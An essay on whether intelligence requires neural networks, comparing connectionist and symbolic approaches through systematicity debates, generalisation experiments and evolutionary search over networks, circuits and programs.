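Representing things by overlapping patterns has practical advantages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the input is noisy or some units fail, a network's output gets somewhat less accurate, whereas a classical computer typically fails completely. This property is called graceful degradation. Similar patterns also produce similar outputs, so a network can generalise without a rule.

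An invented example with eight input units is enough to show both effects. Each animal is a pattern of +1s and −1s across those units, and a single output unit means "flies" when its activity exceeds 0.5. The network learns one fact, that robins fly, by setting the weight from each input unit to one eighth of that unit's activity for the robin. The output for any animal is then the number of input units on which it matches the robin, minus the number on which it differs, divided by eight.

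| Animal | Pattern | Output | Output if unit 1 fails | Output after training on penguins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | + + + + − − − − | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Sparrow | + + + + − − − + | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.86 |
| Penguin | + + + − − − − − | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Trout | + + − − + + − − | 0 | −0.125 | −0.43 |

Nobody trained the network on sparrows, but it classes them as flying because they resemble robins. It can also lose any three units and still give the right answer for robins, with an output of 0.625. If each animal had its own unit, losing the robin's unit would erase everything the network had stored about robins, and training on robins would have no effect on its output for sparrows.

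The same resemblance makes the network wrong about penguins. Changing all eight weights in one step to bring the penguin's output to 0 also lowers the robin's output to 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.44, so the network no longer gives the right answer for robins. Many small corrections that alternate between the two birds solve the problem and produce the last column of the table. But unit 4, the only one that distinguishes a robin from a penguin, then has a weight of 0.5, while the other weights have shrunk to about 0.07. If unit 4 fails, both birds have an output of 0.5 and the network can't distinguish them. The network degrades gracefully only while several units carry the same information, and learning exceptions reduces that redundancy.

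Adding an exception to a rule-based program takes one line. John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, made a related objection to neural networks in his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*. He thought that networks address only one kind of brittleness and don't improve "elaboration tolerance", his term for how easily a system can take in new facts without being rebuilt. Language models have weakened this objection, since they can often apply a new fact stated in the prompt without any change to their weights.

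Neither advantage is unique to neural networks. Error-correcting codes let ordinary computer memory survive the loss of some bits, and a programmer can write a procedure that compares patterns and generalises from the most similar one. Networks have these properties more or less automatically, which matters a great deal for search but doesn't make networks necessary for intelligence.

### The argument from systematicity

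The best-known reply from the symbolic side is Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It begins with an older argument that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so they must build them from a limited stock of parts. Connectionists could answer that nobody's competence is really unlimited, so Fodor and Pylyshyn turned to the premise that certain abilities come together, which they thought nobody could plausibly deny.

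They used "systematicity" for the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Memorising a phrase book would not produce it, because a traveller can learn one phrase without the other. They remarked that nobody can think only seventy-four unrelated thoughts. They expected animals to be systematic too, and were "prepared to bet" that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

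Symbols made of parts easily explain why someone who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". If both thoughts contain "John", "loves" and "the girl" in different positions, the process that builds one can build the other. If each thought has its own unit, the connection between the two abilities is unexplained. Splitting the thought into units for "John as lover" and "the girl as loved" doesn't help because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out, the "John as lover" unit is then no more closely related to a "John as loved" unit than to a "has a handle" unit.

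The parts must also keep roughly the same meaning from one thought to another. Smolensky had doubted this, because the network pattern for "coffee" might differ between a can of coffee and a tree with coffee, and the two patterns might share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the inference "turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris" is valid only if "slower than" is the same relation each time. They saw no way for mere similarity to guarantee the conclusion. This is a good argument about deduction, but Smolensky could accept it for deliberate reasoning, which he already described in terms of rules, and still deny that recognising a face or choosing a chess move works the same way.

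McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, sets out the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a "language of thought", a system of sentence-like mental symbols, it is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument depends on a false assumption, namely that connectionists avoid structured representations. Many had tried to build them. Smolensky's tensor products, which he published in 1990, show how this can work. Let John be the pair of numbers (1, 1) and Mary the pair (1, −1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To put someone in a role, multiply each number for the person by each number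 for the role, which gives four products. Adding the results for both people gives the whole thought:

- "John loves Mary": (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2)
- "Mary loves John": (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

We can find the lover by arranging the four numbers in two rows of two, multiplying each row by the lover role, adding up each row and dividing each sum by 2. The first thought gives (1, 1), which is John, and the second gives (1, −1), which is Mary. The same four units hold both thoughts and no single unit stands for John, yet any person who can fill one role can fill the other.

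Whether this escapes the dilemma depends on what counts as a symbol. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", whereas the code (2, 0, 0, 2) has no separate part for him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks can process such codes correctly without first extracting the parts. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other early models that people had offered as answers to the challenge and finds it generally unclear whether they answered it.

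David Chalmers replied that the argument proves too much, because if it rules out systematicity in every network, it rules it out in the brain. But Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly allowed that networks may implement symbols, and his reply doesn't work against that version of the argument. Several philosophers made the more damaging reply that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Symbols make it easy to build a systematic mind, but explaining why human minds are systematic requires some further fact about how they developed.

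### Memory with addresses

C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King reached a similar conclusion from animal behaviour in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). They argued that a brain needs addressable read-write memory, in which a process can store a value and later find it for use in a new calculation.

One of their examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads straight home. To do this, it must keep a running total of its movements. Suppose it goes 30 metres east and 40 metres north. The total is (30, 40), and home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away. If it then walks 10 metres west, the total changes to (20, 40) and home is about 45 metres away. At each step the ant has to read the old total, add the new movement and store the result. It could not have a ready-made response to every possible journey, because with ten directions to choose from at each step,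 there are 10²⁰ possible journeys of twenty steps.

Gallistel and King doubted that changes in synapse strength could provide such a memory, because a changed connection alters how signals pass but doesn't obviously store a number that other processes can read. They suggested that neuroscientists look for the memory in molecules inside the neuron.

The case for stored variables is convincing, but the case against networks is less convincing, because network units that keep one another active can hold a value and update it. Fruit flies, for example, have a ring of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. The ant's total is nothing like a sentence, and is a symbol only in the sense that it stands for something and enters into calculations.

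### Minsky's case for both

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Marvin Minsky (1990) called the question of whether to pursue symbolic programs or neural networks "simply a wrong question", because each had abilities the other lacked. Symbolic programs could search systematically, rearrange the parts of a complex situation and keep track of subgoals. They handled exceptions, approximate knowledge and analogies poorly, so robots could assemble intricate machinery in factories but not help with housework. Networks were good at recognising patterns and retrieving knowledge, but poor at parsing sentences, analysing causes and reasoning towards a goal.

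Minsky attributed much of the networks' weakness to inadequate short-term memory. In his view, they could hardly do more than one thing at a time above the level of simple association, even though connectionists praised their parallelism. He also denied that a network with little built-in structure is neutral, since every design implies assumptions about which things are similar. The penguin that resembles a robin is a small example. Similarity also depends on the goal. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike for sitting in but may be quite different to carry upstairs.

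He proposed large systems with many kinds of representation, and mechanisms that switch to another when one isn't working. The sentence "Mary gave Jack the book" might call up a picture of the scene, the feel of handing something over, the usual sequence of events in giving, and guesses about Mary's motives, each in a different part of the mind. He thought AI researchers should model their work on biology rather than physics, because a brain has a great many specialised systems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

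Minsky made a good case that a mind needs both sets of abilities, but this doesn't show that it needs two kinds of component. The networks he criticised had little structure, while a transformer can look up any earlier item in its context, which gives it a kind of short-term memory. Many deployed language models also run code and query databases, which is closer to the mixture he had in mind. Experiments can test whether a single trained network can supply both sets of abilities.

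### Tests of systematic generalisation

Early results were mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network by Jeffrey Elman that learned to predict which words could come next in sentences built from a 23-word vocabulary. It handled agreement between a noun and a distant verb even in sentences that were not in its training data. The philosopher Robert Hadley proposed a stricter standard, strong systematicity, which requires a network to understand "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" never appeared as a subject during training.

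Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this kind of generalisation in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simple English, each with a correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice", for example, means jump, jump. They trained recurrent networks, which process a command word by word and pass information from each step to the next. When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the best networks got 99.8% right. In another condition, the training commands included "jump" only by itself but other verbs in all their combinations, and the test used commands such as "jump twice". No network got more than 1.2% right. A person who knows what "walk twice" means can easily do the same with a new verb. In a test of length, the networks were trained on sequences of up to 22 actions, and the best got about 21% right on sequences of 24 to 48.

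A follow-up with João Loula in the same year had a different result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks correctly carried out commands containing "jump around right" after seeing its words only in other combinations during training. They still failed on commands of unfamiliar length. So the networks could recombine words they had seen used in several ways, but could not use a new verb the way they used familiar ones.

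In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni kept a standard transformer and changed how it was trained. They trained it on a long series of tiny invented languages. In each one, the network received a few examples of what the words meant and then had to interpret new combinations. The meanings changed every time, so the network could improve only by getting better at working them out from examples and combining them. On one set of such problems, 25 people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, with similar mistakes. On the SCAN tests with new words, the network made errors on fewer than 1% of the commands. It still failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

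Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network is systematic only because of its training, and that its architecture doesn't guarantee this. That is true, but the result wasn't the lucky accident that critics of connectionism had described, because the training rewarded systematic behaviour. A child's need to understand new sentences might do the same. The network's failure on longer sequences is harder to dismiss, since a general rule for "twice" works at any length.

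### Symbols that training produced

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network uses anything like symbols, so researchers have also looked inside networks. Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues did this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave language models short sequences of arbitrary words that followed a pattern, such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. To continue the pattern with new words, a model has to track which words are the same, regardless of what they mean.

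The study identified three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Heads in early layers replace each word with a code for its role in the pattern, in effect "A" or "B". Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Later heads look up the word that has this role and produce it. To check that these heads caused the answer, the researchers copied the heads' activity from one sequence into another, and the model's predictions changed as expected if the heads work this way.

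In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière watched a related mechanism develop in a transformer trained on small programs with lines such as "a = 7" and "b = a". The transformer had to give the value of one variable, which could take up to four steps to trace, and the programs included other chains of assignments as distractions. Its first answers were random numbers. It then used a shortcut that favoured assignments near the beginning of the program, and finally learned to follow the chain from variable to variable. By intervening on its internal activity, the researchers found that it used its main internal channel as an addressable memory, from which attention heads fetched the values. This memory is close to what Gallistel and King said a brain must have, and gradient descent produced it by adjusting connection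 weights.

Both studies concern simple tasks, and neither shows that language models do most of their thinking this way, but they do show that search over networks can arrive at symbols. Someone who believes that intelligence needs symbols can cite the fact that the networks developed useful variables during training without anyone having put them in. But variables that help with patterns and assignments may play no part in recognising a face. The variables' appearance in a network can also be used to argue that intelligence needs networks, although a programmer could write the same variable look-up in a few lines.

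The results bear more directly on Smolensky's dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn over whether symbolic descriptions of a network are exact. If a description in terms of variables predicted every output of such a mechanism, including its mistakes, the network would be implementing a symbolic program. If it predicted most outputs but regularly missed some that depended on which words filled the roles, Smolensky's comparison with classical mechanics would fit better. The answer may differ between mechanisms in the same model, and finding it depends on how well researchers can work out algorithms from a model's weights.

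## Why blind search does better on some kinds of design than on others

The argument from search depends on the premise that networks improve by small steps and high-level programs mostly don't. Hillis's evolved sorting programs cast some doubt on that premise. Whether it holds depends on how often a small change to a working design produces another that works about as well, rather than one that fails.

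### Landscapes, locality and neutrality

In a fitness landscape, every candidate design has a score, and two designs are neighbours if a single change turns one into the other. Blind search moves from neighbour to neighbour. If it accepts only improvements, it stops at the first local peak it reaches, a design with no better neighbour, even when a much better design is only two changes away.

The landscape depends on which changes are permitted as well as on the designs. If one mutation could rewrite an entire program, every program would be a neighbour of every other, and search would be no better than guessing. So we can't say whether networks or programs have a good landscape until we define what counts as one change.

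Locality is the degree to which small changes in a design cause small changes in its behaviour. The geneticist Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why this matters. Suppose an organism differs from the ideal in 100 independent traits, and a mutation shifts it in a random direction. A shift 1% as long as the distance to the ideal has about a 48% chance of bringing the organism closer. The chance falls to about 16% for a shift of 20% of the distance, and to about 0.1% for a shift of 60%. Large random changes nearly always do harm, so blind search needs a form of design that allows small changes in behaviour.

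Neutrality, the existence of many different designs that behave the same way and are connected by single changes, can lead a search away from a local peak. For example, a circuit of three logic gates might have to compute the exclusive-or of a and b using only OR, AND, NAND ("not both") and NOR ("neither") gates. Gate 1 computes a OR b. Gate 2 computes a NOR b, but nothing uses its result. Gate 3 computes AND with gate 1 as both of its inputs, so the circuit outputs "a or b", which is right in three of the four cases. No single change gets all four right. But gate 2 can change from NOR to NAND without affecting the output. Connecting gate 3's second input to gate 2 then gives "a or b, and not both", which is exclusive-or.

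The spare gate has to change before the new connection is made, while nothing depends on it. If the connection comes first, the output is always 0 and the score drops to two out of four, so selection would probably remove the connection. The circuit can't succeed without the spare gate, because two gates of these types can't compute exclusive-or.

### Mutating the two forms of exclusive-or

The network for exclusive-or described earlier has six weights and three thresholds. Any one of these nine numbers can go up or down by 0.4 without changing any of the four outputs. All nine can also change at once by 0.16, in any combination of directions. Larger changes cause errors, but no change to a single number, however large, makes more than two outputs wrong.

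The one-line program is "output = 1 if a ≠ b, otherwise 0". Its smallest possible change replaces or removes one symbol.

| Form | Single change | Wrong outputs out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | any one number, up or down by 0.4 | 0 |
| Network | weight from a to h₁, from 1 to 0.4 | 1 |
| Network | threshold of h₂, from 1.5 to 2.1 | 1 |
| Network | threshold of the output unit, from 0.5 to 1.1 | 2 |
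| Program | "≠" becomes "<" | 1 |
| Program | "b" becomes "a" | 2 |
| Program | "≠" becomes "≤" | 3 |
| Program | "≠" becomes "=" | 4 |
| Program | "≠" disappears | does not run |

Turning "differs from" into "equals" reverses every output, although the two programs look almost identical. The network has better locality, because its errors arrive one or two at a time, and it has neutrality, which the program almost lacks. (Exchanging a and b would be neutral, but that takes two replacements at once.)

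The comparison is biased toward the network in two ways. First, the network's advantage depends on small mutations. Mutations of 0.4 are harmless because the thresholds happen to lie in the middle of their safe ranges, but mutations of 5 would usually do damage. Second, the one-line program is as short as a program for this task can reasonably be, so it has no redundant steps. A longer program with some redundancy might survive more mutations, and a circuit with no spare gates might survive very few.

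### Neutral paths through logic circuits

Raman and Wagner (2010), in *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, measured neutrality in simulated logic circuits much larger than the three-gate example. Each circuit had four inputs, four outputs and 16 gates in four columns. Every gate was one of five types and took its two inputs from the circuit's inputs or from gates in earlier columns. A list of 52 numbers described each circuit, with three for each gate and one for each output. Two circuits were neighbours if their lists differed in one place.

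There are about 10⁴⁵ such circuits. A function from four inputs to four outputs assigns a four-bit output to each of the 16 possible input combinations, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, functions. On average, then, each function that the circuits can compute is computed by at least 5 × 10²⁵ of them. But the distribution is very uneven. In a random sample of 20 million circuits, a few functions turned up often and most of the others only once.

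Raman and Wagner then studied 1,000 functions in detail. Typically, more than half of a circuit's neighbours computed the same function. Where the sample contained several circuits for one function, the researchers could always get from one to another by single changes that preserved the function. In random walks of 2,000 such changes, nearly 80% of the circuits ended up different from the starting circuit in all 52 places. Single changes could thus replace all of a circuit's gates and wiring without ever altering its function.

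Moving through a series of circuits that all do the same thing is useful because their neighbours differ. After only six changes, more than two-thirds of the functions computed by a circuit's neighbours were new, meaning that none of the starting circuit's neighbours computed them. After 52 changes, over 80% were new. Circuits for different functions also lay close together. For pairs of rare functions, the closest circuits the researchers found were a median of about 10 changes apart, compared with about 44 for two random circuits.

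This is good evidence that neutrality can open routes to new behaviour. It doesn't show that a circuit for any useful function is easy to find, because a new function is not necessarily a better one, and Raman and Wagner did not know whether their results would hold for circuits with thousands or millions of gates. The circuits also aren't networks in the sense used here, because they have no weights, and a gate either changes type or it doesn't. Their redundancy comes from the many ways to wire up the same function.

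### Hanson and the spare gates

The economist Robin Hanson discussed these circuits in his blog post *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?* He wrote that four gates can produce every mapping from four inputs to four outputs, so 16 gates are four times as many as necessary, and that the extra gates make evolution easy.

A simple count shows that the figure is wrong. Suppose each of four gates can compute any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, and can take those inputs from any of seven signals (the four circuit inputs and the three other gates). Each gate then has 16 × 7 × 7 = 784 possibilities. If each output can come from any of the eight signals, the total is 784⁴ × 8⁴, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. This is about 12,000 times smaller than 2⁶⁴, so four gates can produce at most a tiny fraction of the mappings. Raman and Wagner counted exactly for their own kind of circuit and found that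 4.67 × 10⁸ four-gate circuits compute only 4.05 × 10⁶ different functions. These circuits can't even shift the four input bits by one position.

Sixteen gates are four times as many as some functions need, though not in general, and for those functions Hanson's main point still holds. Raman and Wagner show one function built with four gates and with 16, and the 16-gate version is much more robust. They write that minimal circuits may be elegant but would be "utterly unevolvable".

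Hanson then raised a serious objection. If every gate uses resources, selection should favour circuits that do the same job with fewer gates. It would soon remove the spare gates, and the neutral routes with them. The same should happen to a bacterium, which has to make every enzyme it carries. Andreas Wagner answers, in a book that Hanson quotes, that organisms live in changing environments. *E. coli* could lose more than 70% of its metabolic reactions without growing more slowly in one particular environment. But it can live on more than 80 different sources of carbon, and reactions that are useless with one source may be essential with another.

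Hanson was not fully convinced, because an organism adapted to the average of several environments would still do better without anything that none of them required. He suggested that the amount of complexity an organism keeps must change much more slowly than its other features, so that the long-term benefit has time to affect selection. That would require selection for evolvability, meaning how readily variation and selection can improve a kind of design. Wagner (2022) writes that people have speculated about this for decades but that there is still little experimental evidence. The safer explanation seems to be that organisms keep redundancy for some other reason, such as surviving a change of diet.

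Hanson also applied the idea to human brains, proposing that they are general because they contain an unusually large set of mental tools, which can combine in many ways to do the same task. He contrasted this with the skeleton, which changes slowly and has no spare bones to take on new roles. His proposal would fit with the fact that people often recover abilities after brain damage, when other parts of the brain take over, but a single learning system with plenty of spare capacity could recover in the same way.

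More neutrality is not always better, since nothing would improve if every mutation were neutral. *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* compared digital circuits that evolved with perfect components and circuits that had to cope with faulty ones. In the first group, 95% of mutations were neutral, but the second group had a larger share of mutations that improved the circuits and reached better performance in the same number of generations. Neutrality seems to help when it brings new and useful designs within reach.

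### Gradients and random steps

Gradient descent has a different advantage, which depends on differentiability (a smooth slope to follow) and not on neutrality. It moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest, whereas blind search has to try a direction and measure the result.

The difference grows with the number of weights. Suppose a network has n weights and a blind search picks a random direction u of length 1:

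u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ² = 1

A random direction in the space of n weights can be written as a vector u of length 1. The squares of its components add up to 1, and no component is favored, so each square is 1/n on average. The component of u along the best direction is therefore typically about 1/√n in size, which is also the size of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For a million weights it is about 0.001, so the random direction is almost perpendicular to the best one. A very small random step typically changes the error about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the error larger.

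Blind search compares even less well with gradient descent when the steps are longer, because the error surface curves. If it curves equally in all directions, the best possible step along a direction with cosine c reduces the error by only c² times as much as the best gradient step, or a millionth as much when c = 0.001. Backpropagation calculates all million slopes with about as much computation as running the network a few times. These differences largely explain why engineers train large networks with gradients.

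The ease of training networks with gradients can't explain why brains are networks, because natural selection never calculates a gradient. If brains are networks because networks are easy to improve, whatever makes them easy to improve must also help blind search. Locality and neutrality are the obvious candidates.

Locality and differentiability overlap, since a system with a useful slope changes only a little when its parameters do, but each can exist without the other. The exclusive-or network with hard thresholds tolerates small changes and fails one or two outputs at a time, yet it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Neural networks aren't the only differentiable systems. Calculus works just as well on a physics simulation with named quantities such as mass and friction, as long as its steps are smooth. It fails on a choice such as "if a ≠ b", which jumps from one answer to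 another.

### How learning turns a peak into a slope

Some fitness landscapes look hopeless for blind search, however small its steps are. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) constructed an extreme case and showed that learning could solve it. They imagined an organism whose neural net has 20 possible connections and is useful only if each one is correctly present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings works, and an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so the landscape is flat apart from a single spike.

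Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A "1" makes the connection, a "0" leaves it out, and a "?" installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. The correct net has all 20 connections present, so every "0" is a mistake. On each trial, the organism sets all its switches at random. If it finds the correct net, it stops and keeps those settings. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), there are 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 trials in its lifetime. At the start, each gene has a 50% chance of being "?" and a 25% chance each of being "1" or "0". Organisms that find the correct net earlier are more likely to become parents.

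If an organism has k switches and no wrong genes, each trial succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success in a lifetime of 1,000 trials is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Switches left to learning | Average number of trials needed | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

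The spike now has a slope around it. An organism with 15 switches has a small chance of success, one with 10 has a good chance, and one with five almost always succeeds, and early. Each gene that changes from "?" to "1" brings success sooner, so selection can favour it even if the other 19 aren't all right yet.

An organism in the first generation has no wrong genes with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so there are roughly three such organisms. They typically have 13 or 14 switches. Allowing for all possible numbers of switches, an organism somewhere in the population should find the correct net roughly once every two generations. Its offspring are more common in the next generation, and the wrong genes begin to disappear. By about generation 20, according to Houghton, no "0" genes are left, and about 55% of the genes are "1" and 45% "?". The proportions then stay roughly the same. Hinton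 and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to fix the last few connections genetically when learning finds them quickly.

The organisms do not pass on what they learned, so the offspring of a parent that discovered the right switch settings inherit the switches without those settings. Learning affects evolution only by changing which parents reproduce. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this idea in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect.

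Without learning, the simulated population never solved the problem. A population of a thousand would need about a thousand generations to find the correct net once by chance, and mating would then usually destroy it. A child of one perfect parent and one ordinary parent inherits a mixture of their genes, which gives no advantage unless all 20 are right. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that a perfect organism would have fewer than one perfect child on average, so the correct net could not spread. With learning, the average was above one, because a child with a few switches in place of correct genes could still succeed.

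The simulation shows that the effect is possible, but it is harder to judge how much it mattered in nature. Hinton and Nowlan say that the effect helps only where evolution would otherwise be difficult, so biologists who think that natural fitness landscapes already have gentle slopes have little reason to invoke it. The organism must also be able to recognise that it has found the right setting, an ability that has to evolve first. But real learning is better than random guessing, which should make the effect stronger.

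The story is about a neural net, but nothing in the calculation is specific to one. The 20 genes could stand for 20 lines of a program, some left for the organism to fill in. Houghton shows that even learning is unnecessary, because cooperation can also make an incomplete set of genes useful. In a variant with no switches, organisms meet in random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 traits, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of right genes quickly rises from six to 16. At that point a group succeeds 97% of the time and the pressure to improve almost vanishes.

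Networks may still have an advantage if they are the easiest kind of system to adjust during a lifetime. An animal can strengthen a connection slightly after each experience without changing most of its other behaviour. Evolution would then favour networks more because they learn well than because they are easy to mutate.

### No free lunch

Gyges reports in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the no-free-lunch theorems prove any two search methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems. The theorems therefore seem to rule out the idea that one kind of search or design is better than another.

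For example, if three designs, A, B and C, can each be good or bad, there are eight possible landscapes. If someone tries A and finds that it is good, four landscapes remain, and B and C are each good in two of them. The same is true if A turns out to be bad, so no rule for choosing between B and C can do better than chance on average. It makes no difference if B is a neighbour of A, because in half of the landscapes one is good and the other is bad.

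The usual reply, which Gyges also gives, is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Things that work tend to resemble other things that work. For instance, the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so either one is a good starting point for the other.

This reply is right, but it means that the advantage of networks can't be a purely mathematical one that holds for every task. It has to come from a match between networks and the tasks that animals and engineers care about. In many of those tasks, similar situations call for similar responses. For example, a slightly different view of a lion is still a view of a lion. Guessing a password has no such structure, because a password that is almost right is as useless as any other wrong one, so a network would have no advantage at it.

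Smoothness makes it possible for blind search to succeed, but the size of the landscape still affects how long it takes. On a perfectly smooth slope with a million dimensions, blind steps achieve only a tiny fraction of what gradient steps do. Gyges therefore goes slightly too far in adding that size does not matter as long as the landscape is smooth enough to climb.

### Competing conventions

Redundancy can also get in the way, especially when a search combines parts of two parents. Two copies of the exclusive-or network can both work perfectly even if one has its "or" unit first and its "and" unit second, while the other has them in the opposite order. If a child inherits unit 1 from the first parent and unit 2 from the second, each with its connections, it has two "or" units and no "and" unit, so it computes "or" and gets one answer wrong. A child that inherits the opposite halves has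 two "and" units with negative weights, so its output is always 0 and two of its answers are wrong.

Researchers who evolve networks call this the competing-conventions problem, and it gets worse quickly as networks grow. Suppose two parents have the same ten hidden units in unrelated orders, and the child takes the first five from one parent and the last five from the other. There are 252 ways to choose five units out of ten, and only one supplies the five that are missing, so the child has a 1 in 252 chance of getting all ten. Hinton and Nowlan's perfect organism also loses its advantage by mating, but the cause there is an unsuitable partner rather than a different order.

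The problem affects only searches that combine parents, so gradient descent and asexual reproduction avoid it. Sexual reproduction mostly combines members of one species, which inherited the same layout from common ancestors. A search on a computer can label each unit when it first appears and match the parents' units by label. Circuits can also evolve without recombination. *Facilitated Variation* describes circuits of NAND gates that evolved towards goals built from exclusive-or, and its results were the same with and without recombination.

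Programs are hardly easier to recombine than networks. Two programs can store the same quantity under different names or carry out the same steps in a different order, so splicing half of one onto half of the other will usually fail. Competing conventions therefore weaken the case for evolving networks by recombination without giving programs an advantage.

### Random changes to ordinary software

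Experiments on real software challenge the premise about programs more directly. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made single random changes to 22 programs, including widely used tools for compression and text search. Each change copied, deleted or swapped whole statements in the source code, or single instructions in the compiled code. The researchers changed only parts of a program that its tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed every test, and the share was at least 21.2% for every program.

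Poor tests, which can miss damage to a program, explain only part of this result. The researchers included four short sorting programs whose tests ran every statement, and about 27% of the altered versions still passed. They examined 35 surviving versions of one of these programs, bubble sort, by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal variables in ways that had no consequences, and six did some extra or redundant work. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the experiment with a different tool and programming language and reached the same conclusion.

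The neutral versions also form long paths, as they do in logic circuits. Schulte and colleagues started with a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions and applied 250 neutral changes in a row, and the result still passed all its tests. They also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral versions of each, without using any test that could reveal the bug. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one version fixed the bug.

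These results refute the claim that almost any random change breaks a program, but they don't show that programs are as easy to search as networks. All the changes moved or removed statements that a competent programmer had already written, which preserved the grammar of the code and most of its sense. Changing random characters would do far more damage. The experiments also started from programs that worked, and keeping a working program intact is much easier than finding one. Finally, the experiments measured neutrality by counting how many versions passed all the tests. The comparison with networks depends heavily on locality, which would be better measured by how badly the other 63% failed.

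The one-line exclusive-or program is fragile largely because it contains nothing redundant, and the same is true of a logic circuit with the minimum number of gates. Ordinary software, by contrast, has many redundant checks, unused results and steps whose order doesn't matter. Some of the difference that people see between networks and programs therefore comes from whether a design has redundant parts.

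### Searchable designs that are not networks

If blind search needs redundancy and small effects, other kinds of design can supply them. The simplest is a table of answers. For exclusive-or, the table is the four bits 0110, one for each possible input. Changing one bit changes exactly one answer, so locality is perfect, although there is no neutrality. Blind search would find the right table in a few steps by correcting one bit at a time. But a table for 100 yes-or-no inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and learning one entry would not help with the others. A network needs far fewer numbers and usually responds to similar inputs in similar ways.

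Living things offer better examples. Raman and Wagner write that proteins, RNA molecules, gene regulation and metabolism all have large sets of designs that share a function, and that single changes lead from one design in a set to another. Catalán, Wagner and colleagues simulated a simplified cell, from its proteins up to its metabolism, and found the same pattern, with many genotypes for each outcome and a few outcomes far more common than the rest. They note that seemingly unrelated simulations have given similar results. Some of these systems are networks in a loose sense, since their parts interact, but a protein is a chain of amino acids and has no adjustable weights.

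The premise in the argument from search should therefore be that search requires designs in which many changes do little or no harm and some produce something new. Networks meet this requirement easily, short and economical programs do not, and many other designs fall in between. So if intelligence doesn't require networks, it is still unsurprising that the brain is one. But this doesn't justify giving that outcome a probability as high as 0.9, because blind search might have found some other redundant design instead.

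Evolution changes brains indirectly, by varying DNA. The animal's growth and experience then set the connections between neurons. Hinton and Nowlan remark that one gene could influence large numbers of connections at once. The smallest change available to evolution is a change to one letter of the genome, which may have no effect on the brain, a slight effect or a disastrous one. Even though a connection's weight can change by a thousandth, whether brains improve by small steps depends on how development translates genetic changes into connections.

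## Why animals evolved nervous systems

Selection can't favour a design for being easy to improve later, so the first animals with neurons must have gained something from them at the time. This counts against the simplest form of the evolutionary claim.

A weaker form of the claim could still be true. Neurons may have spread for an ordinary reason, such as faster movement, while other kinds of control system also existed. If neural networks were the only kind that kept improving, every intelligent animal would end up with one, even though selection never favoured networks for being improvable. This version concerns what happened after neurons appeared, while most of its rivals concern why they appeared, so several explanations can be true of the same animal.

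| Explanation | Why animals have networks | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Search | mutation and selection improve networks more readily than other designs | evolved control systems without neurons are networks too |
| Ancestry | cells that already sensed and signalled were the available material | the parts of neurons are older than neurons |
| Hardware | cells are slow, so fast behaviour needs many working at once | fast tasks take few steps in sequence |
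| Robustness | brains must keep working while cells die | losing any one cell matters little |
| Compact genome | a few wiring rules can specify a very large network | large brains are repetitive, and small ones need not be networks |
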